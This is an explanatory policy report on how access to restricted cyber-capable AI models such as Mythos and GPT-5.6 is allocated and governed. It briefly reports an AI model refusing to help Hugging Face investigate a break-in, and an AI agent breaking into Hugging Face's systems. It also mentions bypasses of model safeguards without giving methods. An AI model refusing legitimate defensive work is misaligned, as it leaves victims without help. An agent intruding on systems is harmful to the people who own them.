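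OpenAI was faster than Anthropic to give ENISA access. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3. The comparison is weak because OpenAI had already released Astra, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. But *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model, before it got Mythos 5. So the EU could evidently meet one developer's conditions for a restricted model.

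The European Commission's complaint, reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), is strongest when a foreign applicant is as secure and as important as an American one that was given access. It is weaker if the delay comes from checks that American partners also had to pass.

ENISA can use its access to test the model and warn others, but that alone does not protect a European bank, which also needs someone to search its own code. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Brussels looked for a way to let banks and companies test their defenses with the model. The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

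These governments could all bargain using a large market or a close alliance with the United States. Poorer countries have less to offer and may need help more. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warns that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers could target regions with weaker defenses.

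### The rule against Chinese-owned companies

Some companies cannot get access however long they wait. Anthropic already refused customers in unsupported regions such as China, but companies there could buy access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic closed that route in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now excludes any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of companies from an unsupported region, wherever the organization operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

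The security case is that the law in such countries can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff want. China, for example, requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If a Chinese laptop maker used Mythos to find 100 flaws in its products, the Chinese state could learn about them before customers had a patch.

Anthropic also gave a more commercial reason, that these companies could use distillation to compete with American ones. But the rule costs Anthropic sales, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

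The main objection is that much of the harm falls on people who use the excluded companies' products. A family in Kenya with a Chinese router has no say in who owns the manufacturer, but flaws in the router expose the family's passwords. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that finding a flaw often helps everyone who shares the code more than the company that finds it. Companies therefore tend to search too little, and denying them the best tool makes this worse. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms did grow much faster than those by Chinese firms after April.

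The security case against giving such a company direct use of a model that writes exploits is strong, but the case against sharing the model's findings is weaker. Anthropic or a trusted security firm could scan the router's software and send the manufacturer a list of flaws with patches. The ministry would still hear about the flaws, but the manufacturer could protect its customers sooner.

The ownership test is also crude. A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner is excluded even if its engineers, servers and drivers are all in Europe. But a clear ownership threshold makes the rule predictable and harder to evade.

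The rule probably does less good and less harm than it did in November, because Chinese companies can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable model.

### China's own draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

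The draft matters to anyone American developers exclude, because Chinese open-weight models are their main alternative. A ministry in a country without access to Mythos can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers if it can afford the hardware. Nobody can take that copy away, but the ministry can't be sure it will be able to get the next version.

Happe and colleagues call this dependence on two countries a duopoly and recommend public funding for locally trained models. In Europe, the bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral had begun developing an alternative to Mythos before ENISA's offer came.

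### What a small defender can get

An organization in the right country may still be too small to benefit.

| Who | Direct use of a Mythos model | Scans by Mythos 5 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | Any tier it qualifies for | Its own code, on the Enterprise plan | Repairing what it finds |
| Small hospital | Usually the lowest tier | Little use, because other companies own most of its software | Staff |
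| Volunteer maintainer | Lowest tier, as an individual | No, without an Enterprise plan | Time |
| Independent researcher | Lowest tier, as an individual | No, because the code belongs to others | No permission to develop attack tools |

Price is no longer the main obstacle for most organizations. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full simulated attack uses about 100 million tokens, which cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview. After the 68% price cut in November, the same number of tokens would cost a defender about $1,600 to $3,200. A hospital can probably afford that, but a volunteer paying out of pocket may not be able to.

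Paperwork and security controls take roughly the same amount of work whatever the applicant's size, so they are a greater burden on small applicants. If qualifying takes 40 hours (an invented figure), a security department of 200 people will hardly notice, but a hospital with two IT employees loses half a week of each person's time. Replacing API keys every week adds to this burden.

The developer could make the controls easier for small applicants to meet, for example by sending maintainers free physical security keys and replacing their API keys automatically. Waiving the controls would be a mistake, because a thief who steals a volunteer's API key gets the same model as one who steals a large company's.

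Small defenders may also discover too late that they need access. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. Happe and colleagues report that Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Even a two-day approval is slow during a break-in, and a hospital that has never heard of the program won't have applied in advance.

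Other people's access to AI also makes more work for volunteers. The project behind curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Over the long run, about 15% of the reports were valid, but this fell to 5% in 2025 as people sent in more AI-generated reports, and the project stopped paying in early 2026. AI reports then improved, and according to Happe and colleagues, the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones.

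### Do the credits and donations help?

AI developers and other companies have offered small defenders several kinds of support.

| Support (2026) | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation, January | $1.5 million over two years | Money |
| Several companies to open-source security, March | $12.5 million | Money |
| Anthropic to Glasswing partners and other participants, April | Up to $100 million | Usage credits |
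| Anthropic to open-source organizations, April | $4 million | Money |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Usage credits |

In the April donation, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which both work on open-source security, shared $2.5 million, and the Apache Software Foundation got $1.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Willison's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (2026) notes that the Python grant also pays for the foundation's general work.

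Anthropic's contributions in the table come to $135 million in credits and $5.5 million in money, a ratio of about 25 to 1. Credits can be used to find flaws and draft patches, but not to pay volunteers to check those patches, even though checking and patching are the bottleneck. The $4 million would come to about $900 for each of the 4,458 reported open-source flaws that had no known patch in November.

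The Defender Advantage Fund is partly a response to this problem. Its grants support patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so other projects can copy it, and designing software that resists whole classes of attack. However, the credits go to organizations that work with maintainers, and Open Source For You's *Anthropic Pledges US$35M To Secure Open Source Software With AI* reports that Anthropic will start with a small number of larger pilot grants. This is a sensible way to develop shared tools, but the lone maintainer of an obscure library may not benefit for a long time.

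The most useful remedy for a hospital is probably one that doesn't require hiring an AI specialist, such as reviewed results from an approved security firm or repairs by the maker of its patient-record software.

### When a university has access but can't use it

Academics can be left out even after a program admits them. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied this problem in *After the Award* (September 2026), which examined 15 programs that offer researchers AI models or computing power and kept the ten that met criteria set in advance. AI developers ran six of the ten, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

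Lavinda found three hidden conditions across the ten programs, but had expected many. A hidden condition could be, for example, a step that only a university's lawyers could complete. Nine programs stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution.

The programs were much vaguer about what happened after the award. Six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what came of their work. In eight or nine, the public terms did not make clear that recipients could use the award as intended without further action by the institution.

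The last result is uncertain, because the two separate AI-assisted passes Lavinda used to classify the programs agreed on this measure for only five of the ten. Their kappa score was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The count of eight or nine programs also includes every case that was possible or unclear. Just one pass found a definite barrier, and in only one program, Anthropic's team plan for scientists. The study therefore shows that the public terms are often unclear, but not that most recipients get stuck.

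One recipient, Lavinda, was awarded a team workspace with 25 seats but was held up by a US university's policy that staff must contact the IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and the system created a ticket. Nobody had given a substantive answer after 18 days, and the university had still not replied when the paper came out.

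This single case, in which Lavinda was both the researcher and the applicant, shows how an award can stall but not how often that happens. Lavinda also did not compare rich universities with poor ones. Still, Lavinda's suggestion that equal awards can produce unequal access is plausible. A university that already has a contract and a review office can approve an award routinely, while the first applicant at a university without them has to find out who decides.

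Delay also shortens the time recipients have to use an award. An 18-day wait takes up 5% of a one-year term, and 10% of the roughly six months that the Life Sciences Verification Program grants for high-risk work. Developers could instead start the term at first use. Lavinda recommends that developers publish how many recipients ever start and how long it takes them, and that universities name the office responsible and an expected response time.

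### Three rules for the next 1,000 places

Whether these inequalities are unfair depends partly on what the access program is meant to achieve. A developer could give places first to organizations that protect the most people, give every qualified applicant an equal chance, or give priority to the people who are least protected now.

Suppose 10,000 organizations meet the security requirements and a developer has 1,000 places. In this invented example, 500 are major software vendors that each protect 1 million people, 2,500 are mid-sized organizations that each protect 50,000, and 7,000 are small ones that each protect 5,000. The last column counts people twice if two organizations protect them.

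| Rule | Major vendors | Mid-sized organizations | Small organizations | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people first | 500 | 500 | 0 | 525 million |
| Equal chances (average result) | 50 | 250 | 700 | 66 million |
| Least protected first | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 million |
| First 500 by people protected, the rest to the least protected | 500 | 0 | 500 | 502.5 million |

The first rule is hard to improve on for the first 500 places. An equal lottery would leave out 450 of the vendors, and the small organizations that won places instead would still be running those vendors' unrepaired software. So it isn't unfair in itself that Microsoft has Mythos and a village clinic doesn't, provided that the clinic gets the repairs.

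The case is much closer for the last 500 places. Giving them to small organizations instead of mid-sized ones reduces the number of people protected by only about 4%. The change does more good overall if each person served by a small organization gains more than ten times as much as each person served by a mid-sized one. This could happen if the mid-sized organizations already have good security teams and the small ones have no security staff. Someone who thinks help matters more for people who are worse off would support the change even if the difference in benefit were somewhat smaller.

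Many of the least protected organizations could not use a place if they were given one, and would also fail the security requirements for entering the pool. A developer that wants to help them should usually give the place to someone who serves them, such as a nonprofit that runs security for rural clinics or a company that makes cheap routers for poorer countries. The least protected people then get priority, even when the organization using the model is highly competent.

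A lottery is most useful for choosing among applicants too similar to rank. It stops a developer from favoring its best customers, and applicants cannot improve their odds by meeting with a Treasury secretary. It can still reproduce old inequalities, because only those who knew about the program and had time to apply can win.

Anthropic said in June that it would prioritize more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. This policy is closest to the first rule, which does not favor Americans. Applied consistently, the rule would put India's payments corporation ahead of most mid-sized American companies, unless the corporation's security was worse or a government blocked its access.

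## Should developers, governments or an independent body decide?

No developer, government or independent body should make every access decision. A developer is usually best placed to judge individual applicants, because it knows the model and can act within hours. A government has a better claim to stop a dangerous release, because it answers to people who are not the developer's customers. But both have interests of their own, so an independent body should check their evidence.

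| | Developer | National government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its safeguards | Has secret intelligence about attackers, but needs developers' help to test models | Can compare several companies' models if they cooperate |
| Conflict of interest | Sells access and may compete with applicants | Uses the models itself and may favor or punish companies | Depends on who pays it |
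| Accountability | Contracts and reputation | Elections, courts and Congress, though secrecy weakens all three | Depends on the law that sets it up |
| Speed | Hours or days | Hours for an order, months or years for a law | Probably days or weeks for each test |
| Reach | Worldwide, but only its own models | Mainly companies in its own country | Worldwide only if governments agree |

### What each one knows and stands to gain

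In June, Anthropic could run the tests that put the Amazon report in context, while the Commerce Department's order did not explain the danger. But building a model evidently doesn't reveal all its weaknesses, since Anthropic had not found the bypass itself and British government testers had also made progress against Fable 5's filters.

Money can distort a developer's judgment. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model a month early would earn the developer $30 million and be worth $100 million to users, but would cause $200 million of expected damage from attacks. Waiting is better overall by $70 million. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, it gains $10 million by releasing early.

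An official can make the opposite mistake. If the expected damage is only $80 million and the benefits are $130 million, early release does more good than harm. But people notice an attack more readily than a flaw that a hospital could have fixed with the model. Suppose the public blames the official for every attack and gives credit for only a tenth of the benefits. The official then weighs $80 million against $13 million and refuses.

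Liability can correct the developer's incentive but not the official's excessive caution. In the first case, the developer would do better by waiting if it were liable for more than 15% of the damage.

### The White House opposes a wider Mythos release

In late April 2026, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relayed a Bloomberg report that the White House opposed the plan over concerns about security and computing capacity. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials including the AI adviser David Sacks believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is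 not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new members with the government.

The security concern was reasonable, given the risk of leaks. The capacity concern is harder to understand, because a company can normally judge for itself whether it can serve 70 more customers. But the government was also a user, and if capacity was short, new customers could have slowed its work. The NSA already had Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that the White House was discussing wider federal use.

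The two sides had also been disputing Anthropic's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted federal use of its products. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass this designation and use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

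Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the opposition came from fear of leaks, the government's own needs or the earlier dispute. The opposition did not last long, since on June 2 Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations, twice as many as in the April plan.

### The executive order of June 2

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave the government a more regular role in early access. Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it.

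Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, and general availability may come much later. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

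The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that officials keep off the list of partners cannot sue under it.

The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help small defenders that developers tend to overlook, since a government can justify spending money on them even when a company has little reason to seek them out.

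### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the voluntary framework existed, and had been showing the model to officials for about a month. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

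Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted confirmation that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described a process in which OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

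OpenAI said it accepted the limit because this seemed the best way to get to a wider release within weeks, but it did not want the process to become the long-term default. OpenAI's own test results were less alarming than the comparison with Mythos suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI still thought a phased release was sensible, because no test covers every way people might combine a model with other tools.

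The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that Commerce approved a wide release after this testing. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

The public does not know what the testing changed. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He did not specify the changes, and a company that may need government approval for its next model has a reason to praise the government. A short public summary of the weaknesses testers found and the ones OpenAI fixed would have shown whether the delay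 made the model safer.

### A license in all but name

OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing would be risky.

Roytburg and Nolan reported that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". They also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who described it as an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules". Critics fear that officials could use such a system to decide which companies may compete, and that a rejected company would have no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal.

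The events of 2026 show how political favor could enter these decisions, but they don't prove that it did. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes the suspicion understandable. However, the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute, and the two companies' models were similar enough in capability to explain similar treatment.

The government also helps review applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, Specialized Access. Officials have a stronger reason to be involved here, because intelligence agencies may know of threats to critical infrastructure that Anthropic doesn't know about. However, a refused applicant may not be able to tell whether Anthropic or the government objected. Recording who objected and why would help a reviewer check the refusal.

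### What the companies and their critics want

In June, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair process. A draft bill it circulated among lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, and said it arguably made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

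A law with precise conditions protects companies by limiting when officials can act, but the same limits may stop officials from dealing with a danger that Congress didn't foresee. Export controls gave the Commerce Department broad discretion in June, and such a law would give it less. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the conditions still cover the most serious dangers.

OpenAI has put more weight on objective criteria and automated identity checks. These would leave less room for favoritism, whoever ran the system, but someone still has to write the criteria and, as under OpenAI's own rules, decide cases the criteria don't settle.

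Some lawmakers don't want companies to have the last word. Representative Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Schiff pointed to social media as a case where Congress had left companies to regulate themselves and failed, and he favored placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

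### Who would pay an independent body?

Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance group Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that detailed rules would soon be out of date. He wanted a market in which private organizations compete to check AI models and are accountable for what happens in the real world.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) doubted that a new private industry was the best way to assess roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent. It also warned that the testing agency's capacity would limit the strength of any rule requiring assessment before release, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

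The small number of developers also makes private auditors dependent on each client's fees. If an auditor served all five laboratories equally, each would provide a fifth of its income. An auditor that failed one client's model might lose that client and alarm the other four. A regulator could reduce the pressure to pass models by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee charged to every developer.

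Outside audits may begin before any new law passes. In October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose their own auditors, the financial problem remains.

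The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that doesn't depend on American developers for its income and publishes comparisons of their models. Its results can embarrass a company, but it has no power to decide who gets Mythos. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, because they can share a model early without giving up control of its release.

### What three bills in Congress would change

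By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | An advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
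| Blocking | The government can refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and could issue emergency orders almost immediately | The government can block dangerous models |
| Review | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies, who test models before internal or public use | Independent verification organizations |
| Sponsors | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
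| Status | Introduced December 3, as Targeted News Service records | Discussion draft | Revision of a bill from July |

The MONITOR Act would make something like the GPT-5.6 process a legal requirement. Approval would no longer be voluntary for companies, but a law could also give them published standards and a deadline for the decision.

The SAFE AI Act goes further by covering use inside the company, which restrictions on customers cannot reach. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers a financial reason to be careful.

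The proposal's main weakness is delay. Apart from the emergency power, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months.

The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress can draft quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that its sponsors introduced the original version seven weeks after the discussion draft. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws. The revised bill drops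 the override, but its former Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

Other proposals focus on blocking or stopping models. A September draft of a Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, and would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

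The ability to throttle a model might be the most useful part of that bill, because a developer that had prepared narrower controls could comply with an order like the one in June without cutting everyone off.

None of the bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Even if one passed, a power to block general release would not determine which hospitals or testing firms get a restricted model, and someone would still have to vet the applicants.

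### Decisions that reach across borders

The US government can stop an American company from providing AI to a bank in Tokyo, but the bank's customers cannot vote in American elections. Its control abroad is also limited, since it cannot withdraw a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Happe and colleagues warn that national rules encourage companies and users to move to places with weaker ones. They mention one alternative, an international oversight committee resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But a model's weights are harder to monitor than uranium or large industrial sites, because someone can copy them onto a few disks. They also think that current politics favors an arms race.

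An earlier attempt shows why international rules need careful wording. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on arms and dual-use exports, added intrusion software to the agreement's control list. Researchers and companies objected that this would make it harder to report flaws to colleagues abroad. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and members later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues therefore want any new controls to use narrow definitions, exempt research and be drafted with security specialists.

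### Is restricted AI like an unapproved drug?

Drug regulation divides decisions between companies and government. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on a small group, then on larger ones, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether it can go on sale. AI developers similarly start with a few partners and widen access as they learn more.

Seriously ill patients can sometimes get a drug before the FDA approves it. The agency's rules require, among other things, that the patient has no satisfactory alternative and that the possible benefit justifies the risk. A doctor makes the request, the company must agree to supply the drug, and the FDA must authorize its use. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize treatment by telephone.

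A similar emergency route would have suited Hugging Face in July, when Claude refused to help it investigate a break-in. A known security firm could have vouched for the company, and the developer could have granted it a few days of monitored access without giving it a permanent place in a program.

The comparison with experimental drugs is weaker on consent. A patient who takes an experimental drug accepts a risk that falls mostly on the patient. If a defender misuses Mythos or loses control of an account, strangers suffer the resulting attack, so the defender's consent cannot justify early access in the same way.

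Drugs that endanger other people are a closer match. Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects, so when the FDA approved it in 1998, the agency required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to register. This resembles a trusted access program because the drug is legal but available only through a controlled system. The comparison is limited because a patient cannot use thalidomide to attack a power company, while someone could use a powerful AI system to do so.

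Testing an AI model also differs from testing a drug. A clinical trial can show how a drug affects thousands of patients, but an AI safeguard that worked in June may fail in July because attackers deliberately look for ways around it. A model's danger also depends on what else people can download. Reviews would have to be much faster too. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, but an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in about seven.

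A developer can recall a hosted model more easily than a manufacturer can recall a drug, because it can switch the model off without collecting anything from customers. However, customers keep any exploits the model has already written, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once its weights are released.

American drug law also has a useful rule for emergencies. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. A similar rule for AI would have let the Commerce Department stop Fable 5 on the evening of June 12. It would also have given Anthropic an early hearing on the Amazon report, where officials would have had to answer the company's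 evidence.
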